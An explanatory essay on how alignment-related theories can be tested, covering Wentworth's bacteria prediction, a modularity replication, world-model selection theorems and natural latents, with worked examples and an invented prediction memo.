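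The formula for bits supports part of each position. It doesn't depend on when a fact became known, so an old fact can be as good as a new one if the theory made it more probable. But someone who already knows the fact will find it hard to say honestly what probability the theory would have given it. The strength of the evidence also depends on which rival the theory is compared with. Yudkowsky's everyday examples strongly favor his theory over the view that minds don't weigh outcomes at all, but barely favor it over the common-sense view that people pursue what they want, because his theory and the common-sense view both give the examples a probability near 1.

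In later comments, Ngo said he thought most proposed deep theories were too vague even to be wrong, and that the hardest part was making one precise enough to fail. He suspected that expected utility theory, though precise in a few artificial settings, was closer to a metaphor elsewhere. Being asked where it was wrong about AI felt to him a bit like being asked where fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy.

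A commenter called dxu thought this made criticism too easy. Dxu argued that a critic has to identify a part of the theory, explain how AI differs from the cases where that part works, and show that the difference undermines the conclusion. Asking why the theory hasn't made more predictions, in dxu's view, skips those steps. Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because people would also have to accept deep theories linking advanced AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic until somebody refuted them, and such theories are usually flexible enough to "predict" most outcomes.

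For outsiders, Ngo has the stronger argument, because they can't inspect Yudkowsky's intuitions and a successful prediction would be a way to check them. But Ngo showed only that the theory lacked a kind of support it ought to have. Anyone who wants to say the theory is wrong about AI needs to do what dxu asks. Ngo mostly declined to make claims of his own during the conversation, so Yudkowsky had no definite rival view to beat.

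Yudkowsky's one advance prediction hasn't been clearly confirmed or refuted either. The trends that Mazeika and colleagues found fit it, and the largest models they tested named their highest-utility option in more than 60 percent of open-ended questions. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment more directly tests the part about dividing up limited resources, if effort counts as a resource, but found no evidence for it. Yudkowsky had said that networks would do this "by default, usually, roughly", but he gave no threshold, so either side could claim that the results support it.

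### Wentworth's bacteria

Wentworth joined the discussion with a more definite prediction, about bacteria. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources, and can often convert one into another. Wentworth predicted that at any given time it should be possible to assign each resource a value, such that the cell doesn't promote any reaction that uses up more value than it produces.

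This does forbid something. Suppose a cell uses a unit of energy E to turn A into B, and gets no energy back when it turns B into A. If it promotes both reactions at once, then neither can lose value:

v(B) ≥ v(A) + v(E)  and  v(A) ≥ v(B)

Together these imply that v(E) ≤ 0, so energy would have to be worthless. A cell that did this would be a counterexample. With more reactions, the prediction fails whenever some combination of them uses up resources and yields nothing.

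To extend the argument from utility to expected utility, Wentworth turned to stored resources such as fat. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted average of its worth in different possible futures, and the weights should be consistent across resources. If a cell's fat reserves imply a one in five chance of famine, its other reserves shouldn't imply one in two. Wentworth admitted that he had worked this part out less fully. He called these advance predictions because he knew of no results either way, although somebody may already have made the measurements.

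Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, the most likely explanation was that the organism was using the resources for something useful that biologists hadn't understood yet. Another commenter objected that this sounded as if a false prediction couldn't count against the theory. Wentworth disagreed, saying that if researchers investigated the anomaly and found nothing new, it would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

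That reply is a good start, but it leaves out how long they should look and what would count as useful. With enough imagination, a biologist can find a possible function for almost any waste of energy. Wentworth had already named some exceptions, such as cells that burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly to change. If he had completed that list and set a limit on the search, he would have answered most of the objection.

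Ngo called the bacteria a very useful example and wanted more like it. The example shows that someone can make the theory precise outside economics, which was part of what he had doubted. A successful prediction about bacteria would still be little evidence about trained networks, since natural selection produced the bacteria. Wentworth also distinguishes having consistent values from planning towards outcomes, and a bacterium could have consistent values without planning. Yudkowsky's worry about AI was mainly about planning.

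### A prediction memo

A mentee can put all these decisions on one page. The memo below is for an invented experiment in which a small network steers a robot around a simulated warehouse until its battery runs out. Two parcels appear at a time. When the robot collects one, the other vanishes and a new pair appears. Red, green and blue parcels earn different rewards, but training never pairs red with blue.

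If the robot acts as though each colour has a fixed value and each step subtracts a fixed amount, the extra distances it will walk should add up. A robot that will walk up to 4 steps further for green than for red, and up to 3 steps further for blue than for green, should walk up to 7 steps further for blue than for red.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Assumed: training rewards a network for spending a limited battery well. Derived: it trades off parcels as if each colour had one fixed value, even in pairs it has never seen. |
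| Systems covered | Networks of this design that earn at least 90 percent of the best possible reward in training. We exclude any others before testing. |
| Auxiliary assumptions | A step costs the robot the same in every test, so we always test at half battery. The robot can tell red from blue when they appear together. |
| Measure | The number of extra steps at which the robot is equally likely to choose either parcel. |
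| Check on the measure | We retrain one network with a higher reward for green. It should walk further for green than before. If it doesn't, we fix the measure before testing anything else. |
| Rival account | The network learns a separate habit for each pair. Faced with a new pair, it mostly goes to the nearer parcel. |
| Threshold | In at least 8 of 10 networks, the red–blue distance is within one step of the sum of the other two. |
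| Probability of success | Theory: 0.7. Rival: 0.1, set by a colleague who believes it. |
| Strength | Success: +2.8 bits. Failure: −1.6 bits. |
| If it succeeds | We test gambles next, using a closed box that is equally likely to hold red or blue. |
| If it fails | We drop the claim for networks trained this way and cancel the gambling experiment. We then look at how the networks handle new pairs. |
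| Excuses we will accept | The battery level was wrong, or the robot could not tell the colours apart. We have one week to find either. |
| Fixed on | 3 March, before anyone has shown a network red and blue together. |

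## Selection theorems: the project on modular networks

The robot in that memo is imaginary, but McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, Wentworth's mentees at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, took many of the same steps with a real hypothesis. They wanted a selection theorem for modularity. In their posts, they thank Wentworth for a lot of useful advice but don't mention being required to make predictions.

The puzzle came from biology. Animals have separate organs, such as hearts and livers, but when researchers evolve neural networks on a computer by mutation and selection, they usually get networks that work perfectly well even though everything connects to everything. The team cared about modularity because an AI system's goals might occupy one part of its network. Someone who found that part might be able to read it, or freeze it while the rest of the network went on learning. The team highly doubted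 that the freezing plan would work, and offered it only to show why such research might matter.

### Why changing goals might favour separate parts

The leading explanation in biology was that goals vary modularly. If the environment changes in one respect at a time, say in temperature and later in terrain, an animal with separate systems for keeping warm and moving can adapt one without disturbing the other.

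To apply this to networks, the team had to define a modular change, which the biologists had left to judgement. Suppose training switches from one loss, L₁, to another, L₂. The team calls the switch modular if some network that is optimal on L₁ and some network that is optimal on L₂ differ only in the parameters of a single module. The changing arithmetic in the digit program should meet this definition.

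A commenter pointed out a flaw in this. If a network has ten times as many parameters as it needs, one tenth of them can be enough to perform either task, while the rest have no effect. Changing that tenth is then enough to switch between any two tasks, even unrelated ones, so every switch counts as modular. The team agreed. The commenter suggested discarding the irrelevant parameters first, but expected "irrelevant" to be hard to define.

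The team argues that modular switches should favour modular networks because adapting a modular network to a switch means searching fewer dimensions. Training a network with 100 parameters is a search through a 100-dimensional space. After a switch, nearly all 100 parameters of a typical tangled network may have to change, because altering one disturbs the others. In a modular network whose arithmetic takes up ten parameters, only those ten have to change. Trying ten values for each parameter would mean searching 10¹⁰⁰ combinations for the tangled network and 10¹⁰ for the modular one.

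Gradient descent doesn't try every combination, so modularity would help it less. The team guessed that, close to a solution, gradient descent's running time grows at a rate between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself. If so, the modular network would adapt only about three to ten times faster.

### The measure Q

The team also needed a number for how modular a network is. They used Q, a standard measure for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Q compares the edges inside modules with the number that chance would put there:

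Q = (1/2m) Σ [ A(v, w) − k(v)k(w)/2m ] δ(v, w)

Here *m* is the number of edges, A(v, w) is 1 if an edge joins nodes *v* and *w* and 0 if not, and k(v) is the number of edges at *v*. The last factor, δ(v, w), is 1 if the two nodes are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes.

In a network of two triangles joined by a single edge, with each triangle treated as a module, six of the seven edges lie inside a module. Each triangle has seven of the fourteen edge-ends, so if the ends were paired at random, about half the edges would have both ends in the same triangle. Q is therefore 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Moving one of the two corners on the joining edge into the other module lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one module lowers it to 0. A program tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest Q. The team then adjusted the result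 for the average Q of randomly assigned edges.

Applying Q to a neural network requires choosing how to turn its weights into the edges of a graph, and different choices can give conflicting answers. Connections can also cancel out. If a unit sends a signal to an output by two routes, with weights of +3 and −3, Q may count two strong connections although nothing gets through. The team wanted to measure shared information instead, but found that two parts that never communicate can share a great deal of information simply because each encodes the input well.

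### A failed replication with eight pixels

Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that changing goals produce modular networks, and the team tried to repeat one of their experiments. The team used networks with fewer than twenty units and trained them by simulated evolution rather than gradient descent. The input was a "retina" of eight pixels, four wide and two high, where certain patterns could appear on the left or the right. With the fixed goal, the task was to detect whether there was a pattern on the left *and* one on the right. With varying goals, the task alternated every few rounds between *and* and *or*.

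Kashtan and Alon got non-modular networks when the goal was fixed. When the goals alternated, they got networks with one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two modules' outputs. Only the final part had to change each time the goal switched.

The team got tangled networks both times. They tried different mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents, and the networks stayed tangled.

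They hadn't copied the original experiment exactly. They used a simpler method to choose which networks would reproduce, and they skipped Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, which evolved circuits of logic gates. They argued that an effect as general as the 2005 paper suggested shouldn't be sensitive to small changes in the setup. They were still working on a more exact copy to check this.

That argument is an auxiliary assumption, and a simulation in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* gives a reason to doubt it. When the goal was modular, mutations that multiplied the strength of a connection led to modular structure, but mutations that added to it did not. This makes some sense because multiplying a connection close to zero usually leaves it close to zero, while adding to it can bring it back. The team tried different mutation rates, but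 that wouldn't have revealed an effect of the mutation rule.

The team weren't alone in getting a null result, however. The simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated the targets for networks of genes, and modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings, or when only half of the target genes counted. But the effect also has theoretical support. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) built a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which changing goals produce modular structure and speed up evolution. So changing goals can produce modules under some conditions, but it isn't yet known how broad those conditions are.

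### What the dimension count had missed

The team nearly dropped the hypothesis. *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, a 2013 paper by Clune and colleagues, changed their minds. Its experiment used almost the same retina task, but with a fixed goal and a penalty on connections. By default, the penalty depended on the connections' squared length. With the penalty, the networks became modular. Clune and colleagues then switched the goal once, from *and* to *or*, and the modular networks adapted faster than the non-modular ones.

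Modular networks did cope better with a change, even though repeatedly changing the goal hadn't produced them. The team's explanation was that the dimension count compares a modular network with a *typical* tangled one, whereas evolution keeps the best networks it finds. Suppose the final unit of a modular network adds two signals, each 0 or 1, and compares the total with a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 turns *and* into *or*. Some tangled network may also contain a single parameter that happens to have the same effect when changed. Such networks are rare, and a fixed goal doesn't favour them, but evolution selects for them if the goal switches between *and* and *or* hundreds of times.

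The team could have noticed this without an experiment. They had already asked whether a tangled network might need even less change than a modular one, but they took the question seriously only after the replication failed. In their write-up they admitted that "we wish we'd seriously considered that earlier too". This is a reasonable argument for making beginners test their ideas.

The team derived a new prediction from the new explanation. If repeated switching rewards networks tuned to one particular switch, then drawing each goal at random from a large set, with the same subtasks but no repeats, should remove that reward. Modular networks should then outcompete others without any penalty on connections. This goes beyond accommodation, because the team hadn't yet run the experiment and its result could contradict their explanation. They also named a rival explanation, that their simulated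 evolution couldn't find the modular solutions, and were designing experiments to distinguish the two. It was also possible that networks would fail to learn anything from goals that changed so much, which would leave the hypothesis untested.

### Ten experiments and one person to code them

By then the team had several theories but few results, because only one member was writing code for experiments. The team published a list of ten experiments and asked readers to run them. Wentworth's MATS teams also had one experimentalist each, so untested theories could easily accumulate there too.

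| Experiment | What the team expected |
|---|---|
| Train an image network on pairs of digits while the arithmetic keeps changing | More modular than with fixed arithmetic |
| Shift the parameters of modular and tangled solutions slightly | Loss rises more slowly around the modular ones |
| Rerun Kashtan and Alon's logic-gate experiment | Left open |
| Penalise connections, with a higher charge for long ones | More modular |
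| Use subtasks that depend on each other in sequence | Left open |
| Compare networks of different sizes | Perhaps more modular as they grow |
| Measure modularity before any training | Left open |
| Add fresh noise to the images and labels | Perhaps more modular, since the network has to discard information |
| Compare several modularity measures on one small network | Left open |
| Build tools for visualising how the loss behaves around a solution | Nothing specific, but perhaps new hypotheses |

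About half the entries include a direction, and none includes a threshold. The team had already tried the second experiment on the retina task, where their expectation seemed to hold. For the seventh, they described two scenarios for a network with random weights. In one, noise wipes out signals before they travel far, so nearly every part behaves like a module. In the other, everything affects everything else, so modules appear only if training creates them. The team didn't say which scenario they believed, so neither result could have counted against them.

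### A reader tries the digits

One reader ran a small version of the first experiment on pairs of MNIST digits. The reader trained some networks to output *x* + *y* for all 100 passes through the data. Others were trained to output *ax* + *by*, with *a* and *b* chosen at random every 10 passes from the nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8. For the last 10 passes, *a* and *b* were both 1, so both groups finished on the same task. The reader hid the result so that others could guess it first.

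The reader wasn't happy with any measure of modularity, and settled for keeping one digit fixed, changing the other and seeing how much the network's activations moved. If *v* and *w* are the lists of activations before and after, the score is

|v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

In a modular network, the units that handle the unchanged digit should stay the same, so a lower score is meant to indicate more modularity. The networks with fixed arithmetic scored about 0.68 ± 0.02 over four runs. Those with changing arithmetic scored about 0.55 ± 0.05 over roughly four runs, excluding one or two that failed to learn.

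The difference in scores is probably real, because the gap is large compared with the spread, but it is much less clear that the networks differ in modularity. A network that ignored its input would get a perfect score of 0. The networks with changing arithmetic spent only a tenth of their training on the final task, so some of the drop could be because they responded less to the digits.

The score also can't detect mixing. If one unit holds *x* and another holds *y*, we can replace them with units that hold (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Each unit then mixes both digits, but every length and distance stays the same, and so does the score. The test shows that changing goals had some effect on the networks, which is about as much as the reader concluded, but not that the networks became modular.

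The team continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and turned from the randomly sampled goals to the definitions needed to test them convincingly. The next post listed in McDougall's sequence is about finding the "true name" of modularity, by which the team meant a definition that captures modularity itself and not just a stand-in. The last post is about what determines the breadth of the basin around a solution, a question closely related to the local learning coefficient.

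### Which data make a network modular

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of definition in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. In their experiments, a network has to output certain quantities, called sources, and they count it as modular if each unit depends on at most one source. Since they choose the sources, they don't have to search for the modules.

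Their main theorem is about a simple linear network that must reproduce its sources exactly, without negative activations and with as little energy as possible. Energy here is the sum of the squared activations plus a charge for the squared weights. Consider a unit that carries two sources at once:

z = s₁ + s₂ + b

The constant *b* has to be large enough to keep *z* from going negative, but a large constant costs energy. Suppose each source ranges from −1 to 1. Two separate units need a constant of 1 each, which costs 1² + 1² = 2. If both sources are sometimes −1 together, the mixed unit needs a constant of 2, which costs 4, so separate units are cheaper. But if the smallest sum in the data is only −1.2, the mixed unit costs 1.2² = 1.44 and mixing is cheaper. (This assumes that the sources are uncorrelated, so that the other costs balance.)

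So the network's best design depends on whether extreme values of the two sources occur together, that is, whether a plot of one source against the other has data in its corners. The full theorem gives the exact condition. In one case, deleting a single data point changed the best design from modular to mixed.

Earlier researchers had proved that sources produce modular units when they are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one reveals nothing about the other. That suggests a rival account, that dependence between the sources causes mixing. Dorrell and colleagues derived three predictions that conflict with this account. First, networks should mix the sources less as the missing corners get smaller, and eventually become fully modular. Second, deleting data from the middle of the plot should reduce modularity less than deleting corners. Third, correlations that leave the corners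 filled should have little effect on modularity.

They tested these on nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a single pixel lights up in an image, and the network outputs which region it is in and where in that region. The researchers created the same amount of statistical dependence either by removing corners from the data or by adding correlations that kept the corners. If dependence were what mattered, both methods should have had similar effects, but removing corners caused far more mixing. The pattern also appeared in a network that reconstructed its inputs, one trained on realistic images, and several recurrent networks, which process inputs over time.

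This is close to the ideal in the previous section, because the theory and a real rival made different predictions about the same measurement. The predictions were still loose, with phrases like "relatively well" instead of thresholds. They also apply only under certain conditions. Without the energy costs and the ban on negative activations, the network in the pixel task didn't become modular even when its sources were independent. Dorrell and colleagues also used the theory to explain two conflicting experiments on how animals' brains encode rewards and locations. Because those results were already known, the explanation is an accommodation and supports the theory less strongly than the pixel task does.

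### World models in capable agents

Another group of selection theorems concerns what an agent must know. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to cope with enough changes in its surroundings must have learned a model of what causes what. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals in one environment, and defines a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

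The proof uses a series of bets. The agent must try an action 100 times, and its first move commits it to betting either that at most *k* attempts will lead to *s′* or that more than *k* will. A capable agent picks the likelier option. If it picks "more than *k*" for small values of *k* and switches at about *k* = 30, the probability that the action leads to *s′* must be about 0.3. Anyone who can watch the agent's choices can repeat this for every state and action without looking inside the agent.

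The theorem bounds the error of the resulting estimate:

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, and δ is the agent's failure rate. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent achieves every goal at least half as often as the best possible agent. For a transition that happens half the time and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one with δ = 0.5. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

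They tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ equals 1, the formula divides by zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet a simplified version of the method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank with *n* at roughly the rate in the formula. The experiment couldn't have refuted the theorem, but it showed that the premise failed for every agent they tested and suggested that doing well on average might be enough for the method to work.

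Theorists have since worked on both points. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that the premise fails for a large class of imperfect agents, those whose choices are deterministic and depend only on the current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent does worse than that rate allows on some long enough goal. They replaced the single guarantee with separate ones for individual transitions, based on goals that isolate each one.

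*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which takes the term "selection theorem" from Wentworth, shows that good average performance is enough, even for agents that act partly at random. Nayebi also proves results for worlds that the agent sees only in part. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) came out of the Dovetail project on random choices and partly hidden worlds. It also reduces the range of goals that the agent must handle. Neither paper's main results come with an experiment on a trained network.

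One of Nayebi's results concerns a different kind of modularity from the one McDougall's team wanted. If an agent's tests fall into separate groups, its memory must keep the distinctions that each group needs. A network could do this even if every unit mixed information for all the groups, so the result doesn't yield a prediction about Q.

Many goals are needed because the best policy for a single goal contains too little information to describe the environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), that policy contains *n* log *m* bits about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, but describing such an environment can take up to 1,900 separate probabilities.

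In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved that agents which can carry out certain instructions must have a model of the relevant part of the world. They then used language models to plan for a simulated robot arm, and found that predicting only the relevant actions worked better than predicting everything. The experiment supports using partial models for planning, but it doesn't test whether capable agents contain them.

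The closest thing to a mentee testing such a theory on neural networks is the work of Alistair Letcher, who carried it out as part of MATS, with Richens among the co-authors. Letcher designed the method, proved the theorems and ran the experiments, so there was no queue for a coder. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied agents that learn no explicit model of their environment, only how much reward each action will bring in each state. When an action leads to a definite next state *s′*, a consistent agent's estimates satisfy

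value of action = reward at s′ + γ × (value of s′)

where γ is a discount for delay. Normally an agent uses its experience of *s′* to learn the values. Letcher and colleagues took the values and rewards as given and solved for *s′*. In a maze with a single goal, this may not give a unique answer, because two squares can be equally far from the goal. A second goal, closer to one square than to the other, tells them apart.

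Their theorem requires infinitely many goals for a continuous environment with the kind of reward they used. They trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to just four positions, and the method still recovered the arm's motion almost perfectly. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model came close to the best possible performance on new goals, including reaching a target speed, although the original agents had only pursued positions. The theorem didn't cover the case of four goals, so this success was a surprise rather than a prediction derived from it.

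Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. We would expect this from the theory, but we would also expect it if bigger networks learn everything better. A better test would hold network size fixed and vary the number of goals.

In a second environment, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. The agents may have learned the same slightly wrong model, or the method may have added the same error to both. Running the method on exact values calculated from the true physics would help show which.

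## Natural abstractions: attempts to test the hypothesis on networks

Letcher's two car-driving agents had different goals but ended up with nearly the same model of the car's motion. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, such agreement should be common and extend to concepts that people use, such as trees and dogs. Wentworth set out to test this in 2021. He and his collaborator David Lorell now have several theorems, but the large experiments that bear on the hypothesis have come from people working from other theories.

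### Three claims and an experiment for each

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system. A gear has a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learning systems come to use roughly the same summaries.

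Wentworth proposed testing abstractability by simulating a realistic system in low-level detail and measuring how many numbers it takes to carry the information that reaches distant parts of the system. He would test human-compatibility with the same kind of simulation, checking whether a person would recognise those numbers. To test convergence, he would train a network in a simulated environment whose abstractions he already knew, then look for them inside the network.

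Only the convergence experiment needs a trained network, and he lacked the tools for it. He had no practical way to calculate the abstractions in a complicated simulation, or to check efficiently whether a network had learned a particular one. He hoped eventually to prove which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, though he wasn't sure what such theorems should look like. His final goal was a "thermometer for abstractions" that he could point at the real world to see whether it detected familiar objects.

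A reviewer of the post asked what would count as success or failure. The simulations are fairly easy to judge. If a simulated gearbox needs a million numbers to describe each gear, abstractability fails there. The convergence experiment is harder to judge, because a network might have learned an abstraction in a form the experimenter didn't think to look for.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's early mathematics handled approximation badly, and real abstractions are nearly always approximate. His main remedy is the natural latent. A latent is a variable that we don't observe directly but that helps explain what we do observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once you know the latent, the parts of the system give you no more information about each other. Redundancy means that you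 can work out the latent from any one of the parts.

Suppose somebody flips a coin 1,000 times, and its probability of heads, or bias, is 0.7. Call the first 500 flips X₁ and the last 500 X₂, and let the latent Λ be the bias. Someone who doesn't know the bias and counts 357 heads in the first half will expect a similar number in the second. The bias mediates between the two halves because, once they know it is 0.7, they will expect 350 heads in the second half whatever the first count was.

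Redundancy holds less exactly. An estimate from 500 flips has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

so the first half might suggest a bias of 0.71 and the second 0.69. If we round the bias to the nearest tenth, each half gives the right answer nearly 99 percent of the time. But rounding makes mediation slightly worse. Someone who knows only that the bias lies between 0.65 and 0.75 can use the first half to judge whereabouts in that range it is, and so learns a little about the second half.

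Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow a small error ε in each condition, measured in bits:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,  H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε,  H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here I is the information that the two halves still share once you know Λ, and H is your remaining uncertainty about Λ after seeing one half.

Their central theorem is that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that is redundant across them. In the exact case, this follows because the mediator accounts for everything the parts have in common. If each part alone is enough to work out some quantity, the parts have that quantity in common, so the mediator must contain it.

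They apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of any latent Bob might use that also mediates. No other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. For example, Bob might remember the first 500 flips, which count as a mediator because X₂ adds nothing about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from those flips alone. Bob could instead remember the last 500, so the redundancy condition requires that her latent be recoverable from either set.

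The guarantee still holds approximately when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and ask whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only a second batch of 1,000 flips is uncertain about the answer by just 0.058 bits on average, because the two batches usually agree unless the bias is close to a half. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias is uncertain by at most about 0.12 bits.

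### From coins to activations

A mentee who wanted to turn this into a prediction about a network would need several auxiliary assumptions.

The theorem covers agents that assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. A network that generates images may come close to assigning such probabilities. But a digit classifier outputs only a label, and nobody can read off the probability it assigns to the left half of an image given the right half.

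Somebody also has to choose the parts, and a latent might be natural for one choice but not for another. Wentworth expects the local structure of the physical world to settle this, since neighbouring patches of space, unlike scattered ones, belong together. One critic wasn't convinced, because physicists reasonably describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it, and these quantities mix information from every particle.

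Even with the parts fixed, there may be far too many natural latents. Robert Adragna, a fellow at Dovetail, points out that "dog" can be a natural latent for a whole collection of dogs, and that the dogs in any subset also have something in common. Ten dogs have 1,023 non-empty subsets. The theorem doesn't determine which of these shared features a network will learn.

Finally, the theorem is about information and doesn't specify how a network stores it. This matters for the most obvious experiment, which is to train a probe (a second program) to read the latent from the network's activations. Success would show very little, since a good enough probe could also read the coin's bias from the raw flips. The interesting claim is that the network keeps the latent and discards most other information. Wentworth and Lorell's intuitive reason to expect this is that a natural latent is the smallest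 mediator, so a system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel will tend to send the latent.

That does yield a prediction. Suppose a network reads the first 500 flips, compresses what it has learned into a single unit, and then predicts the number of heads in the next 500. The unit's value should depend on how many heads there were and not on their order. But any statistician would expect the same, because the number of heads contains all the information in the first 500 flips that helps predict the rest, so the result would barely favour natural latents over ordinary statistics. A more revealing experiment would replace the single unit with a thousand and test whether the network still discards the order. The theory makes no clear prediction for that case, because the argument depended on the information passing through a narrow channel.

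### Small checks on MNIST and the 2023 review

In the summer of 2022, Wentworth ran some early, fairly simple experiments on MNIST networks, based on the idea that abstractions are the information that travels far. At the end of that year, he reported that calculating natural abstractions, in a certain local sense, had worked quite well in a network that generates images. He later explained that this was a small MNIST network and that his standard for success was low, since he accepted any change to the image that looked natural.

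Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the research in *Natural Abstractions* (March 2023), after checking their understanding of it with Wentworth. They found it worrying that there had been no major experiments almost two years after he announced the project, because he considered the hypothesis mainly empirical. They thought people studying the insides of networks were already making progress on whether different systems learn similar concepts, and weren't sure Wentworth's theory was much closer to a major test than at the start.

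They also separated two claims that people sometimes conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that the mathematics of redundant or conserved information describes those abstractions well. Researchers can gather evidence for universality without using Wentworth's mathematics.

The evidence on universality was mixed. Image networks often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But a 2014 paper on convergent learning had found some features that appeared in one network but not in others, and a 2019 paper found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. Chan had also worked on a 2023 study in which networks learned different representations of the same mathematical tasks, in different orders, even with the same architecture and sequence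 of data.

Wentworth accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the theory didn't yet cover how systems encode abstractions, that its theorems depended on infinite limits, and that he had been a bit overexcited about at least one claim. But he defended his approach to experiments. He said he ran them when they gave him information about the right answer, not to produce an impressive, defensible proof. In his view, academic incentives push people to make their results hard to attack at the expense of information. He added that he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form that outsiders could assess. For the details still missing, he said, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

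One reviewer agreed that researchers can worry too much about being defensible, but saw an opposite danger in thinking constantly about important problems and never getting a result anyone can use.

Wentworth's policy makes sense for choosing his own next step, but it is much less help to anyone else. A mentee doesn't have his private evidence, and an outsider can't tell whether a researcher is gaining information efficiently or just forming impressions. Writing down what he expected from each MNIST check, even roughly, would have taken him very little time, and other people could have learned from the outcome.

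### The image editor

Wentworth and Lorell began their most ambitious attempt to test the hypothesis on a network later that year. They thought natural latents had removed the main theoretical barrier, so they could start on the theory-practice gap, the work of getting a theory you believe to work on a real system. They decided to build an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let a user change them. Similar tools already existed, but if natural latents match human concepts, this one should let users change things they care about, such as the position of one person's head.

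They spent three to four months on it, from late 2023 into early 2024, using the easiest and crudest method at each step. They hoped crude methods might be enough, and that if not, they would at least learn something from the failure. The editor did not work very well. Wentworth judged the results about as good as the earlier ones on MNIST, but they had set a much higher standard this time. By his account, they also got little useful feedback, and both came to consider the project a pretty major mistake.

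It may seem odd that an experiment can fail and teach so little. But suppose the project relied on five shortcuts, and that if the theory was right, each had a 60 percent chance of being good enough. The editor would then have worked with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If the theory was wrong, say the chance was 1 percent. A working editor would have provided about 3 bits in the theory's favour. A failure provides

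log₂(0.92 / 0.99) ≈ −0.1 bits

so anyone who began with even odds should end up at about 48 percent. These numbers are invented, but any project with many shortcuts will have the same problem, because failure is likely whether or not the theory is true.

It is also hard to tell from a bad picture where the fault lies. If an edit turns a person's head but also smears the background, any of four faults could have produced the smear. The theory might have identified the wrong latent, the program might have calculated the right one too crudely, the network might store the latent in some other form, or the edit might have pushed the activations to values that never occur in normal use.

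The convergence experiment from 2021 would have helped to separate them. Wentworth and Lorell give the colour of a bicycle as an example of a redundant variable, because you can tell it from any small patch of the bicycle in a picture. A simple program could draw thousands of pictures, each showing one coloured disc in a random position. If the method couldn't find the disc's colour in a network trained on those pictures, the next step would be to fix the method, since the experimenter would know what there was to find. If it succeeded with discs and failed with photographs, the cause would have to be something in the photographs that the disc pictures lack.

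### Physical systems and a proof by computer

After the editor, the two returned mostly to theory. In *The Plan*, Wentworth still expected to get feedback largely from ordinary physical systems, but he also wanted to find laws about what networks represent. He calls these the territory-first and mind-first prongs. In the territory-first prong, he looks for properties of a physical system that make a particular abstraction suitable for it, such as the collisions that wipe out most of the information in a box of gas.

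On the mind side, a researcher would train several kinds of networks on images or video and look for regularities in how they represent what they have seen. Ideally, the researcher would learn how networks store the structure of their environment before knowing what that structure is, and could then read the structure from the network. Wentworth describes this side as wide open. He thinks singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably necessary but doesn't answer the main question.

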